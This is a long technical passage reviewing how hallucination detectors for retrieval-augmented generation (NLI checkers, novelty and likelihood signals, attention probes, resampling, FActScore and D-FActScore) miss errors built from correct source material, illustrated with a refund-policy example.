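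In a second test, on five datasets, the system could choose which questions to answer. When it answered only the 20% it was most confident about, it reached an F1 (a measure of word overlap with the reference answer) of 81.6. Combining its own confidence with the NLI model's raised this to 87.1. NLI models trained only on standard entailment data did poorly as the sole source of confidence, and the best results came from adding training pairs made from questions and answers. Results fell on every dataset when Chen and colleagues joined the question to the answer instead of converting the two into a statement.

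They then examined 300 of the NLI model's errors by hand, 100 from each of three datasets. The sums of their counts are:

| Cause | Accepted an answer marked wrong | Rejected an answer marked right |
|---|---|---|
| Bad conversion of the question | 5 | 2 |
| Bad rewriting of the passage sentence | 0 | 11 |
| Mistaken entailment judgement | 26 | 109 |
| Passage does not support the answer | 0 | 67 |
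| Support lies elsewhere in the passage | 0 | 31 |
| Acceptable answer with different boundaries | 23 | 0 |
| Faulty annotation | 26 | 0 |

Many of these are not really model errors. In 67 cases the answer was right but the passage didn't support it, so it was reasonable for a faithfulness check to reject it. In 49 of the 80 acceptances, the problem was in the reference answers. The other 31 were genuine acceptances of wrong answers, 26 of them by the NLI model.

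One of those 26 is a wrong-span error in a full sentence. A user asked who "darrell" is the brother of in *The Walking Dead*, and the passage says Merle Dixon has a younger brother, Daryl. The question-answering model selected "Daryl" instead of "Merle Dixon". The converter produced the statement that Daryl is Darrell's brother, and the NLI model accepted it. The user's misspelling probably made the error harder to detect, since it hid that the statement made Daryl his own brother.

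Conversion errors are few, but one kind matters here because it produces true statements that don't answer the question. When asked the age of the vice president of the United States, the question-answering model returned "Mike Pence". The converter then wrote "Mike Pence is the vice president of the United States", which was true at the time but didn't give his age. Given the Business customer's question and the answer "Standard customers have 30 days", a converter could likewise just repeat the answer, which the passage entails. Conversion reliably repairs a bare answer only if the converter keeps the question's subject and the kind of information requested.

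### Conversion since 2021

Later work has not settled on conversion as the best way to include the question. AlignScore used a converter to make training examples out of question-answering data, but the finished detector does not require one. Wang and colleagues found that many of the resulting statements were of poor quality and that training on them reduced performance. Joining the question and answer without rewriting them worked better, and using a larger language model as the converter did not help. This seems to conflict with the 2021 finding by Chen and colleagues that conversion beats joining, but they ran a model already trained only on full sentences, whereas Wang and colleagues were training a model, which could learn to handle the joined form.

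Wang and colleagues tested on AttrScore, a benchmark that includes a question with every answer, but they scored only the answer against the context. Some of the benchmark's faulty items contain a wrong answer in place of the right one. On this set, AlignScore's AUC was 0.627 and their improved model's was 0.663. The missing question can't fully explain these low scores, because other faulty items had the wrong context and some test sets without questions gave similarly low results.

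Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026), in *How Correct Is Your Answer?*, returned to conversion with 11,000 examples of questions and answers rewritten as statements. Their small converter matched the reference wording exactly in 76.7% of test cases, and most of its other outputs kept the meaning. They convert both the system's answer and a known correct answer, and an NLI model compares the two statements, s_p and s_g, in both directions:

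D(x → y) = P(entailment) + 0.3 × P(neutral)

CAP = 0.85 × D(s_g → s_p) + 0.15 × D(s_p → s_g).

For the Business customer's question, the correct answer gives "Business customers have 14 days" and the wrong one gives "Business customers have 30 days". These statements contradict each other, so the score should be close to 0. Given two answers of different quality, the method ranked them correctly 77.7% of the time, compared with 61.1% for the best of five older measures. The method needs a correct answer for comparison, so a developer can use it to test a system but not to check live replies. Yotkova and colleagues warn that conversion mistakes directly affect the score, especially when the input is long.

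Other systems include the question when they extract claims. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) prompts a language model with the question, part of the answer and one sentence from it, and has the model decide whether the sentence can stand as a complete statement. In the prompt's examples, a fragment can become a statement if the question is how companies "are improving" their sustainability practices, but not if it is how they "can improve" them. A list of actions is a set of claims about what companies do when it answers the first question, but only a set of suggestions when it answers the second.

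Rewriting a sentence using the rest of the answer is a weaker remedy. In an experiment reported in *MiniCheck*, GPT-4 used earlier sentences of the answer to fill in missing references. It changed 57% of the claims in one set of long answers, but the largest MiniCheck model's average accuracy across the benchmark fell by 0.6 points. Earlier sentences can show what "it" refers to, but there are none if the whole answer is "30 days".

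### The pull of shared words

Given the full claim "Business customers have 30 days to request a refund", the detector has enough information to reject it. It may still accept the claim, because the passage contains almost the same sentence about Standard customers.

NLI models learned to associate shared words with entailment because the two often go together in their training data. *HANS*, a test set from 2019, measures this habit. As *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) explains, its pairs target three shortcuts, called lexical overlap, subsequence and constituent. A model using them accepts a statement because its words all occur in the premise, because it copies an unbroken stretch of the premise, or because it copies a complete grammatical phrase. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) gives an example of the kind of pair involved:

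> The judge and the president advised the scientist.
>
> The scientist advised the judge.

The second sentence uses only words from the first but swaps the adviser and the person advised, which makes it a simple example of a recombination error.

*UNMASK* (2026), a study of shortcuts in text classifiers, reports results for BERT-base, a small language model from 2018. After training on MNLI, a standard collection of sentence pairs, the model classified 84.6% of new MNLI pairs correctly but only 52.4% of HANS pairs, where guessing gives 50%. On the HANS pairs with high word overlap and no entailment, it classified 9.5% correctly, labelling the rest as entailed. The study's method, which finds shortcuts automatically and trains the model to rely on them less, raised the figure to 54.3%, with large differences between training runs. It also lowered MNLI accuracy by about one point.

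Ordinary test sets can hide the problem. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a benchmark about Southeast Asian cultures, tried a rule that ignores meaning and labels pairs with the most shared words as entailment, those in the middle as contradiction and those with the fewest as neutral. The rule was right on 57% of the unfiltered examples. After filtering, it was right on 54% of the normal set and 40% of the hard set.

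PAWS, another test from 2019, uses pairs of sentences with nearly the same words. Many pairs differ in meaning because two words have been swapped, as in "flights from Paris to Rome" and "flights from Rome to Paris". In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, a detector that only matched names got an AUC of 0.517 on PAWS, close to guessing, while SummaC got 0.882 and AlignScore 0.983. AlignScore's training data included PAWS, so its score shows only that a model can learn to distinguish such pairs. Wang and colleagues left PAWS out when they averaged results on unfamiliar kinds of data.

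AlignScore still depends on wording in other ways. When Wang and colleagues misspelled Marie Louise as "Mari Louze" in a claim about her marriage to Napoleon, the score fell only from 0.991 to 0.965. When they changed "2,000 ft" to "2000 ft" in a claim about mountains, it fell from 0.981 to 0.021, although the meaning was the same. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) paraphrased legal summaries without changing their facts and also found large drops in AlignScore's scores. MiniCheck's scores hardly changed under such rewrites, which is useful but doesn't show that it would detect a swap that changes the facts while keeping the same words.

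Word overlap with the source is a poor guide to whether an answer is sound when the errors are small edits to correct answers. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) measured the share of word sequences in answers to financial questions that also appeared in the context. In an earlier comparison on the same documents, this share was 0.21 higher for the typical sound answer than for the typical faulty one. When the faulty answers were targeted edits of sound ones, the gap shrank to 0.05. In *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026), a study of assistants that fill in values for software tools, more than half of the unsupported values appeared somewhere in the conversation.

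Recent detectors still make enough errors that this bias could account for many of them. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, tested several detectors on four collections of summaries. When the detectors checked claims one at a time, average balanced accuracy was 65.2% for the larger AlignScore model, 67.1% for the open version of HHEM and 71.2% for a MiniCheck model with 7 billion parameters. These averages combine all kinds of error, so they don't show how many of the misses come from shared words. The HANS figures come from a much older and smaller model. The bias is well established in NLI models of that generation, but its size in the verifiers of 2025 and 2026 is uncertain.

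### Best-chunk scoring and split evidence

Taking the best chunk can turn one mistaken judgement into a pass. Suppose a detector splits the refund passage into sentences and tests "Business customers have 30 days to request a refund". The scores below are invented:

| Sentence in the passage | Entailment | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Standard customers have 30 days to request a refund. | 0.60 | 0.05 |
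| Business customers have 14 days. | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| Annual subscribers have 60 days. | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The 0.60 entailment score is a mistake caused by shared words. The NLI model correctly found that the next sentence contradicts the claim, but the highest entailment score is still 0.60, so a cutoff of 0.5 accepts the claim. SummaC uses only entailment scores by default. MiniCheck merges contradiction with lack of evidence in training because contradictions were rare in its benchmark. A document that refutes a claim then counts no more against it than an unrelated document.

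Taking the maximum also means that adding context can raise a claim's score but never lower it. If each irrelevant piece had an independent 2% chance of scoring above the cutoff by mistake, the chance of at least one such mistake among 50 pieces would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Real mistakes aren't independent, but a long context still gives an unsupported claim more chances to score above the cutoff by mistake.

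Splitting a page into chunks can cause a detector to make mistakes even if its NLI model is perfect. Suppose the refund page has a heading, "Standard customers", followed by "Customers have 30 days to request a refund". If the heading ends up in one chunk and the sentence in the next, the second chunk seems to cover all customers. The model correctly judges that this chunk entails that Business customers have 30 days, so the detector wrongly concludes that the page supports that claim.

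A similar problem can arise within a conversation. In an example from *MiniCheck*, one speaker reports that airlines blame factors outside their control, like weather and labour problems. Another replies, "I believe those are in their control," then concedes that weather isn't and insists only on labour. According to a summary, experts disagree with the airlines about both. The first part of the reply supports the summary, but the concession shows that the summary is wrong about weather.

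MiniCheck's training data addresses this kind of case. GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support a fact only in combination, then a document containing both and a second version with one of them missing. The claim and most of the document's content stayed the same, but the label usually changed from supported to unsupported. Training on such pairs makes word overlap a much less useful shortcut. The largest of the original MiniCheck models reached 74.7% balanced accuracy across ten datasets, compared with 70.4% for AlignScore and 75.3% for GPT-4. It cost less than 1/400 as much as GPT-4.

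Claims in those ten datasets rarely need evidence from widely separated places, and MiniCheck is designed on the assumption that a single document is enough to support each claim. If a true claim needs two documents, it may score low against each one, and the detector will raise a false alarm. Yang and Huang (2026), in *Logic Matters in Lightweight Hallucination Classification for RAG System*, identify this as a weakness of compact detectors. They built a test set that keeps the retrieved documents separate and a classifier that uses the relations between them. The classifier matched or beat large language models on several datasets.

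A developer can also join the documents into one long premise, which avoids splitting the evidence but brings back the long inputs that caused the NLI model's error in SummaC's example. Newer models handle length better. Vectara's *Hallucination Detection* compares two of the company's own models on interview summaries. The open HHEM-2.1 caught 53% of the unsupported summaries when the source was under 4,608 characters and 33% when it was longer. The commercial HHEM-2.3 had nearly the same balanced accuracy on short sources (78.5%) and long ones (78.2%).

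## Novelty and context-reliance signals, which pass copied words

Many detectors check for material in the answer that is missing from the context, or for signs that the output did not depend on the context. They do not judge entailment. Both methods are much better at catching the invented reply "45 days" than "30 days", which the model took from the passage.

### New words, names and numbers

The simplest novelty signal is the share of the answer's words that do not occur in the context. A narrower version counts only names and numbers. For the refund passage, these signals give:

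| Answer | New words | New numbers | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Business customers have 45 days" | 1 of 5 | 1 of 1 | No |
| "Business customers have 30 days" | 0 of 5 | 0 of 1 | No |
| "Business customers have 14 days" | 0 of 5 | 0 of 1 | Yes |
| "Business customers get two weeks" | 3 of 5 | 1 of 1 | Yes |

The copied error gets the same score as the correct answer, and the correct paraphrase looks at least as suspect as the invented number. Counting word sequences is of limited help, because every two- or three-word sequence in "Business customers have 30 days" occurs somewhere in the passage. The shortest new sequence, "Business customers have 30", is four words long, and a signal that looks for new four-word sequences will also flag most paraphrases that are correct.

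A detector can tolerate rewording if it compares meanings instead of words. Shen (2026), in *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, turned the question, each passage and each sentence of the answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. Shen then linked passages to answer sentences, to the question and to each other wherever their similarity was at least 0.4, and scored the resulting graph:

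score = (coverage + support + connectivity − isolation) / 3.

Coverage is the share of answer sentences linked to at least one passage, and isolation is the share linked to none. Support is the share of passages that a sentence is linked to, averaged over all sentences. Connectivity is the share of sentences connected to the question by a chain of links. The score ranges from −1/3 to 1, and it reaches 1 only if every sentence resembles every passage.

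One faulty answer in RAGTruth got that score. The question was how to clean under a laptop keyboard without removing the keys, and GPT-4's answer included a step that the passages did not support. Its phrasing followed the passages so closely that every measure in the graph indicated a sound answer. This may not be a recombination error, because Shen doesn't record whether the parts of the unsupported step came from the passages.

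Over the whole test set, a classifier trained on the graph measures reached an AUC of only 0.556. Faulty answers scored lower on average than sound ones for three Llama-2 models, as intended, but higher for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B. Shen suggests that the GPT models' mistakes stay closer to the wording of the passages, which would make such signals less useful as models improve. The evidence for this is thin, because only 4.4% of GPT-4's answers were faulty, which would be about six of its 146 test answers, and the reversal disappeared for all three models when the similarity cutoff was raised to 0.6.

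### Recovering hidden words from the source

A more elaborate signal tests whether each word of the answer is predictable from the source. Yamada and Arase (2026), in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment*, trained a small language model to do this in four steps:

1. Hide one token of the answer.
2. Give the model the source text together with the rest of the answer.
3. Compare the model's representation of the gap with its representation of every source token, and keep the highest similarity.
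4. Flag the hidden token if that similarity is below 0.68.

The best-matching source token also serves as evidence for the reader. Training used RAGTruth's annotations to raise the similarity for sound spans and lower it for faulty ones. The test set contained 900 answers to questions and 900 news summaries. For the answers, the source text included both the question and the passages.

The results differed greatly by type of error. Recall here is the share of faulty characters that the method flagged:

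| Type of error | Recall, questions | Recall, summaries | Recall, both | Faulty characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evident baseless | 87.6% | 50.1% | 75.8% | 34,261 |
| Subtle baseless | 91.2% | 37.7% | 82.9% | 6,565 |
| Evident conflict | 14.0% | 16.6% | 15.8% | 8,161 |
| Subtle conflict | No cases | 18.3% | 18.3% | 339 |

The figure for subtle conflicts is based on only 339 characters, a few sentences of text, while the figure for evident conflicts is based on much more text. The overall recall on questions, 82.7%, obscures the weakness because conflicts made up just 7.5% of the faulty characters in that task. The method also raised many false alarms on questions, where only 40.9% of the characters it flagged were faulty.

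One of the researchers also checked 700 words by hand. The method misjudged 32 of the 41 words in conflicts, compared with 12 of the 71 baseless words. Yamada and Arase suggest that this happens because a contradicted statement always has closely related text in the source. The text around a hidden word in the answer then resembles the text around some word in the source, so the two representations are similar even if the words conflict.

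In one example, a passage reports that a pharmacists' association opposes laws that require or prohibit its members' participation in lethal injections. The answer says that the association "urged" laws prohibiting participation. The method matched "urged" to the right part of the passage with a similarity of 0.787, so it accepted the word.

Another example contains a wrong-subject error. The passage describes two American employment discrimination laws, the FEHA and the ADA. It says that the ADA applies to private employers with four to fifteen employees and that the FEHA affects more employees. The answer assigns "four to fifteen" to the FEHA and "twenty or more" to the ADA. The annotators marked both halves as faulty. The method caught "twenty", which had a similarity of 0.471. Yamada and Arase do not report a score for the misplaced "four to fifteen", but the phrase occurs word for word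 in the passage, so the model should recover it easily.

### Likelihood with and without the context

Instead of comparing words, a detector can remove the context and measure how much less likely the answer becomes. If a sentence came from the passages, a language model should find it harder to predict without them. Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, calculated this gap for each sentence y of an answer:

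gap(y) = (1/|y|) Σₜ [log p(yₜ | y₍<t₎, c) − log p(yₜ | y₍<t₎, ∅)].

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the sentence, y₍<t₎ is the answer text before token t, c is the context and ∅ is an empty context. A sentence with a small or negative gap is suspect. The model that supplies the probabilities, called the scorer, generates no text and need not be the model that wrote the answer, so the method works on answers from a commercial model with hidden internals.

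Whether this catches a copied error depends on how well the scorer reads the passage. Suppose that two scorers each receive the Business customer's question and rate the number in the reply. All the probabilities below are invented:

| Number in the reply | Probability without the passage | With it, good scorer | Gap | With it, confused scorer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 2.77 | 0.25 | 1.61 |
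| 30 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.70 | 1.95 |
| 45 | 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.69 | 0.01 | −0.69 |

Both scorers rate "45" as the most suspect. The good scorer also separates "30" from "14", because the passage makes "14" far more likely and "30" barely more likely. The confused scorer mixes up the two kinds of customer, so the passage raises the probability of "30" even more than that of "14", and the wrong answer looks better supported than the right one. A scorer of the same kind as the model that made the mistake is likely to make it too.

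Averaging over a sentence also weakens the signal. In a ten-token sentence whose other nine tokens each have a gap of 1, replacing "14" with "30" lowers the good scorer's average only from 1.18 to 0.94. Averaging over a whole answer weakens it further. Bouke found that scoring each sentence separately, instead of giving every sentence its answer's average, raised the AUC by 0.057 on RAGTruth.

The RAGTruth sample had 600 responses, half of them faulty. The gap alone reached an AUC between 0.717 and 0.745 across six scorers. Bouke then trained a classifier that combined the gap with the effect of removing each of five chunks of the context in turn, the sentence's length and its ordinary predictability. With the largest scorer (14 billion parameters), this classifier reached 0.773. It outperformed ContextCite, a method for tracing answers to their sources, but did worse than MiniCheck reading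 the full context (0.831) and a language-model judge (0.853).

On baseless sentences the combined classifier scored 0.770, and on evident conflicts 0.777. Measured this way, contradictions were no harder to detect than additions.

The signal was weakest on short answers to factual questions, with an AUC of 0.634 on a benchmark called RAGBench. If the scorer learned the answer in training, removing the passage barely changes the answer's likelihood, so a well-supported answer looks suspect. Bouke also warns of the opposite mistake, where an unsupported sentence on the same topic as the context can become less likely when the context is removed, and so escape detection. "Business customers have 30 days" is such a sentence, since nearly everything in it came from the passage.

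### Why the two studies disagree about conflicts

A recall of 16% can be consistent with an AUC of 0.777, because recall depends on the threshold. The precision and recall that Yamada and Arase report for summaries imply that their method wrongly flagged about 1.5% of the sound characters. At that false-alarm rate, a detector with an AUC of 0.777 would catch about 14% of the faults if its scores followed bell curves of equal width for sound and faulty items. That is close to the 16.6% they found for evident conflicts in summaries. For questions, the false-alarm rate was about 7%, and the same calculation gives 34%, well above the 14.0% they found.

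A strict threshold can therefore explain much of the low recall in summaries, but not the difference between types of error, since the method applied the same threshold to baseless errors and caught far more of them.

That difference more likely comes from what each method compares. Words with opposite meanings can have similar representations when they occur in similar sentences, as "urged" and "oppose" did. A language model that predicts the next word makes a finer distinction. When its input includes the association's opposition to certain laws, it can give "urged" a low probability even though the word fits the topic. The scorer in the sensitivity study was also about 35 times larger than the alignment model.

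The two studies also used different material. Of the 213 faulty sentences in Bouke's test set, 121 came from a task in which models turn structured business records into prose. Yamada and Arase left that task out. Bouke's classifier rated whole sentences, counting a sentence as faulty if any part of it was. A sentence with a contradiction may contain other signs of trouble, such as unusual length, that a test on individual words would not use. Running both methods on the same sentences would show how much each difference contributes.

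Even that would not measure errors built from correct source material, because the "conflict" label is only a proxy for them. The label also covers errors with invented words, such as "twenty" in the employment-law example, and it misses source-built errors that the passage does not contradict, such as a false motive linking two real events. RAGTruth's labels also contain mistakes, which limits any comparison based on them.

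Neither study divided the faulty spans by whether their words occur in the context, which would be a direct test. Judging from how the alignment method works, it might do even worse on copied conflicts than on conflicts in general, because a copied word is easier to recover than a new one like "urged".

### Attention to the context

Some signals use the internals of the model that wrote the answer. When a language model chooses the next token, components called attention heads assign weights to the earlier tokens, and each head's weights add up to 1. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, suspected that a model attends less to the context when it makes things up. For each head, they calculated a lookback ratio:

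LR = A(context) / [A(context) + A(new)].

A(context) is the average weight per context token, and A(new) is the average weight per token of the answer so far. Suppose a head gives a total weight of 0.6 to 100 context tokens and 0.4 to ten answer tokens. The averages are 0.006 and 0.04, so the ratio is 0.006 / (0.006 + 0.04), or about 0.13.

The ratio stays at 0.13 however the head distributes its 0.6 within the context. All of that attention could fall on the sentence about Business customers or on the sentence about Standard customers. The formula measures only how much attention goes to the context, but detecting a wrong-span error requires knowing where in the context it goes.

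Chuang and colleagues trained a classifier on the ratios from all 1,024 heads of a Llama-2 model, averaged over each span of its output. The heads do different jobs, so the classifier might find indirect signs of a copied error, such as an unusual pattern across heads. They trained it on answers to questions and tested it on summaries, where it reached an AUC of 0.853 when given the boundaries of the faulty and sound spans. The AUC fell to 0.661 when the classifier had to scan the text in chunks of eight tokens, as it would in normal use. Newer detectors, including *LEMON* (2026), still use the ratio as an input.

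### Copying heads against stored knowledge

A model may attend to a passage and still answer from what it learned in training. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) tried to measure both influences in *ReDeEP*. Their context score takes the 10% of context tokens that an attention head attends to most, averages the model's internal representations of them, and measures how similar that average is to the representation of the token being generated. Researchers often treat a model's feed-forward layers as its store of facts, so the knowledge score measures how much such a layer changes the probabilities of possible next words.

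They found that 1,006 of the 1,024 heads in a Llama-2 model had a higher average context score in sound responses than in faulty ones. The heads most associated with errors also tended to be copying heads, which carry information from earlier tokens forward. The detector adds up the knowledge scores P of selected layers and subtracts the context scores E of selected heads:

suspicion = Σ αP − Σ βE,

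where α and β are positive weights. The result is averaged over the response.

Suppose the model copies "30" from the sentence about Standard customers. The copying heads worked, so E should be high. The model has little stored knowledge of an invented company's refund terms, so P should be low. Both values make the answer look less suspicious. The formula is meant to detect a model that strays from its passages, but in the refund case the model misread the passage it used.

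The better version of ReDeEP reached an AUC of 0.746 on RAGTruth responses from the smallest of the three Llama models tested. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) showed that flagging every response written from structured records and passing everything else did nearly as well, with an AUC of 0.712. This rule worked without examining the answers because 86% of that model's responses in the records task were faulty, compared with about half in the other two tasks. They also measured the token-by-token version of ReDeEP within single tasks, where its AUC was 0.636 for question answering and 0.395, worse than guessing, for records.

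Two later papers build on this idea. *LUMINA* also compares the use of context with the use of internal knowledge, and aims to require less tuning. *TPA* calls this two-way division incomplete and divides each token's probability among seven sources, including the user's question, the retrieved context and the answer so far. Separating the question from the context could help with some errors. But *TPA* still treats the context as a single source, so it credits "30" to the same source whichever sentence the number came from.

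### Probes on hidden states

At each layer, a language model computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. A probe is a small classifier trained on hidden states to predict whether an answer is faulty. Unlike the lookback ratio, a hidden state can carry information about which customer a number belongs to, because it depends on all the preceding text. A probe could therefore detect a copied error, but a high benchmark score doesn't show that the probe compares the answer with the context.

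Magata and Shimomura, in *Do RAG Hallucination Probes Need the Context?*, tested this by feeding finished answers through a model alone, with the question, and with both the question and the context. One test used PHANTOM, a benchmark of questions about long financial documents. With the question and context included, their probe reached an AUPRC of 0.97. AUPRC summarises how precise a detector stays as it catches more of the faults, and guessing would score the share of faulty items in the test. The answer alone accounted for 80.6% of the probe's advantage over guessing.

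If half the answers were faulty, for example, the full probe would score 0.47 above the baseline of 0.5. A probe given neither the question nor the documents would still score about 0.5 + 0.806 × 0.47 = 0.88.

Such a probe must be using something about the answers themselves. Giving it the documents as well helped slightly, so the full score was not entirely an artefact. In another test, Gemini 2.5 Flash was told to write the wrong answers, and a probe given only the answer did nearly as well as one given the full input. The answer-only probe did much worse on TruthfulQA, a set of short answers written by people. A plausible reason is that a model told to write a wrong answer leaves traces in its style.

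Style can't show whether "Business customers have 30 days" is right, because the same sentence would be correct if that were the policy on the company's page. So any part of a probe's score that comes from the answer alone isn't evidence that the probe can detect errors built from correct source material. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction* makes a similar objection about clues in the question.

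*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) found four benchmarks that make the problem worse by putting the correct answer and the wrong one in the same prompt. On one of them, HaluEval, a simple comparison of the two texts reached an AUC of 0.98 without access to a model. On 500 RAGTruth responses, which models had written freely, all 22 methods tested scored between 0.43 and 0.57.

Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, got much better results on the same benchmark. A separate "observer" model reads the context, question and response in one pass without generating anything. Their probe averages the observer's hidden states over the response, at a layer near the middle of the network, and a simple classifier turns this average into a probability that the response is faulty. With four observers, it reached AUCs between 0.879 and 0.894. They trained it on 15,090 responses,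 compared with 400 in the earlier test, which may explain much of the difference.

The probe also did better than prompting the same four observer models to judge whether any part of the response was unsupported, which gave AUCs between 0.418 and 0.728. The researchers used one untuned prompt, so a better one might narrow the gap.

Response length alone gave an AUC of 0.664, since longer responses are more often faulty, but comparing only responses of similar length lowered the probe's score only slightly, to 0.881. Averaging separate AUCs for the three tasks gave 0.859 for the best observer, so differences between tasks contributed a little to its score. Rathmayr and colleagues did not isolate other features of the responses. An answer-only test like the one on PHANTOM would show how much the context contributes.

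Because the observer reads the question, the probe has the information it needs to reject "Standard customers have 30 days". But it isn't trained to do so, because its training labels mark a response as sound if the context supports all of it, whether or not it answers the question. The probe's input is also averaged over the response, so one wrong number in a long answer makes up only a small part of it.

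### Agreement between resampled answers

Resampling methods ask the model the same question several times and treat disagreement as a sign of error. SelfCheckGPT compares an answer with the other samples and checks for contradictions. Semantic entropy groups the samples by meaning and calculates

H = −Σ p log p,

where p is the share of samples in each group. If six of ten samples say "14 days" and four say "30 days", H is about 0.67. If all ten say "30 days", H is 0, the lowest possible value, and the wrong answer looks as certain as an answer can.

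Even when the samples disagree, entropy gives one score for the whole set. The six right answers and the four wrong ones all get 0.67, which indicates that the question is difficult for the model but not which answer is correct.

A model can misread a passage the same way repeatedly. If the sentence about Standard customers comes first and matches the question's wording most closely, the model may answer from it every time. An invented number isn't tied to any sentence in the passage, so it is more likely to change between samples, although a model can also repeat an invention consistently.

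*When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studied repeatable errors using questions that give several clues about a person and offer two candidates. In one example, the person was associated with Warner Bros. Records but not with an act called the All-Stars. The model chose Eric Clapton, who was associated with the All-Stars, instead of the correct answer, Rod Stewart. The researchers attribute the error to the record label's stronger association with Clapton in the model's training data, which they say outweighs the clue that rules him out.

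They then looked at questions about scientists for which a separate test had shown that the model knew the necessary facts. On these, SelfCheckGPT had an AUC of 0.593 and semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.518. They attributed 57% of the errors to a misleading clue and 26% to unstable reasoning, which gives different answers on different attempts. SelfCheckGPT did considerably better on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with an AUC of 0.790.

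Their own method removes the most influential clue and measures how the model's preference changes. The preference often moves to the correct candidate if the original answer was wrong, while the model more often ends up with no clear preference if the original answer was right. A classifier trained on these changes reached an AUC of 0.910 on the questions about scientists.

These questions came without retrieved passages, so the results apply to RAG only by analogy. In the refund case, the misleading clue would be the sentence about Standard customers. Deleting it might change the model's answer from "30 days" to "14 days", while the model might never make that change if asked the same question ten times with the full passage.

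## True evidence attached to the wrong subject

Context-reliance signals depend on how a model produced its answer, while claim-by-claim checkers test each claim in the answer separately. Separate tests show the user which part of a long answer to distrust, but they discard the connections between claims, and a wrong-subject error can consist entirely of a wrong connection.

### Scoring a text fact by fact

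Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, had language models write biographies and measured how much of each one Wikipedia supported. If A is the list of atomic facts in a text y, and C is the source used for checking, the score of the text is

f(y) = (1/|A|) Σ 1[C supports a].

The sum runs over every fact a in A, and the bracket is 1 if C supports a and 0 otherwise. A model's FActScore is the average of f over the prompts it answers, so declining to answer doesn't lower the score.

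Human annotators produced the first scores. The automatic version works much like Ragas, except that a search model retrieves Wikipedia passages separately for each fact.

In 2023, ChatGPT's biographies contained about 35 atomic facts each, and human annotators gave them a FActScore of 58.3%. Perplexity, which searches the web before it answers, scored 71.5%. Scoring each fact separately was more informative than scoring whole sentences, because about 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

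Fact-by-fact checking can catch a wrong-subject error if the claim names its subject. Perplexity wrote that William Waldegrave's grandfather was James II. According to Wikipedia, James II was the grandfather of James Waldegrave, the diplomat who first held the title that later passed to William's father. The faulty claim names William, so an annotator who finds the right sentence can reject it.

Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind the score: nobody would dispute whether the source supports a given fact, every fact matters equally, and the source doesn't conflict with itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, repeats them. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, point out that the method also assumes that true facts always combine into a true text.

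### Two men called Dick Hanley

Wikipedia has pages on two men called Dick Hanley, a swimmer and a figure in American football. Chiang and Lee gave a 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 model passages about people with that name and asked it for a biography. The model combined the two into one man, with the swimmer's birth in 1936 and the football figure's death in 1970. Each fact in the biography was supported by one page or the other, so its FActScore was 100%, even though neither man had that life.

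A simplified version shows why the score can't register the mistake. The first of these texts keeps the two men apart and the second merges them:

> Dick Hanley the swimmer was born in 1936. Dick Hanley the football figure died in 1970.
>
> Dick Hanley was a swimmer and football figure. He was born in 1936 and died in 1970.

Both texts can break down into the same four atomic facts: Dick Hanley was a swimmer, Dick Hanley was a football figure, Dick Hanley was born in 1936, and Dick Hanley died in 1970. The score depends only on this list, so two texts with the same list get the same score, no matter which source the checker uses or how well it judges each fact.

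In logical terms, FActScore asks whether for every fact there is some person whose page supports it. A sound biography needs more than that: there must be some one person whose page supports every fact. If S(e, a) means that the page on person e supports fact a, the two conditions are

∀a ∃e S(e, a) and ∃e ∀a S(e, a).

The second condition implies the first, but the Hanley biography meets only the first.

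Splitting the text differently could help. An extractor might write "Dick Hanley, the swimmer born in 1936, died in 1970", which neither page supports. But that claim is no longer atomic, and a checker that splits text into smaller facts is more likely to drop the words that connect them.

Checking each citation separately has the same weakness. If the merged biography cited the swimmer's page for his birth and the football figure's page for his death, each citation would be accurate. Chiang and Lee make this objection to citation recall, a measure of whether the cited documents fully support the text.

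### Verifying a group of facts against one person

Chiang and Lee's replacement, D-FActScore, adds two steps before verification. It first sorts the facts into groups A₁ to Aₙ, putting two facts together if a reader with no outside knowledge might think they describe the same individual. It then links each group to the person in the source who matches it best, and only the part of the source about that person, Cᵢ, can support the facts in the group:

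D(y) = (1/|A|) Σᵢ Σ 1[Cᵢ supports a],

where the inner sum runs over the facts in group Aᵢ.

The two simplified Hanley texts now get different scores:

| Text | Groups | FActScore | D-FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 2 | 4/4 | 4/4 |
| Merged | 1 | 4/4 | 2/4 |

The four facts in the merged text form a single group, and each man's page supports only two of them. With perfect verification, D-FActScore cannot exceed FActScore, because the whole source supports any fact that one person's page supports. The gap between the two scores measures how much of the text comes from other people's pages.

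To see how often models do this, Chiang and Lee built AmbigBio, a collection of 500 names, each shared by several people on Wikipedia (4.6 on average). They retrieved five passages for every name and told the models to write a biography from those passages alone. The prompt included the page titles, with labels such as "(Swimmer)", so the models had information they could use to tell people apart.

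Three annotators then checked 100 biographies from each of three models:

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | Separate biographies per text | People described per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama-2, 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |
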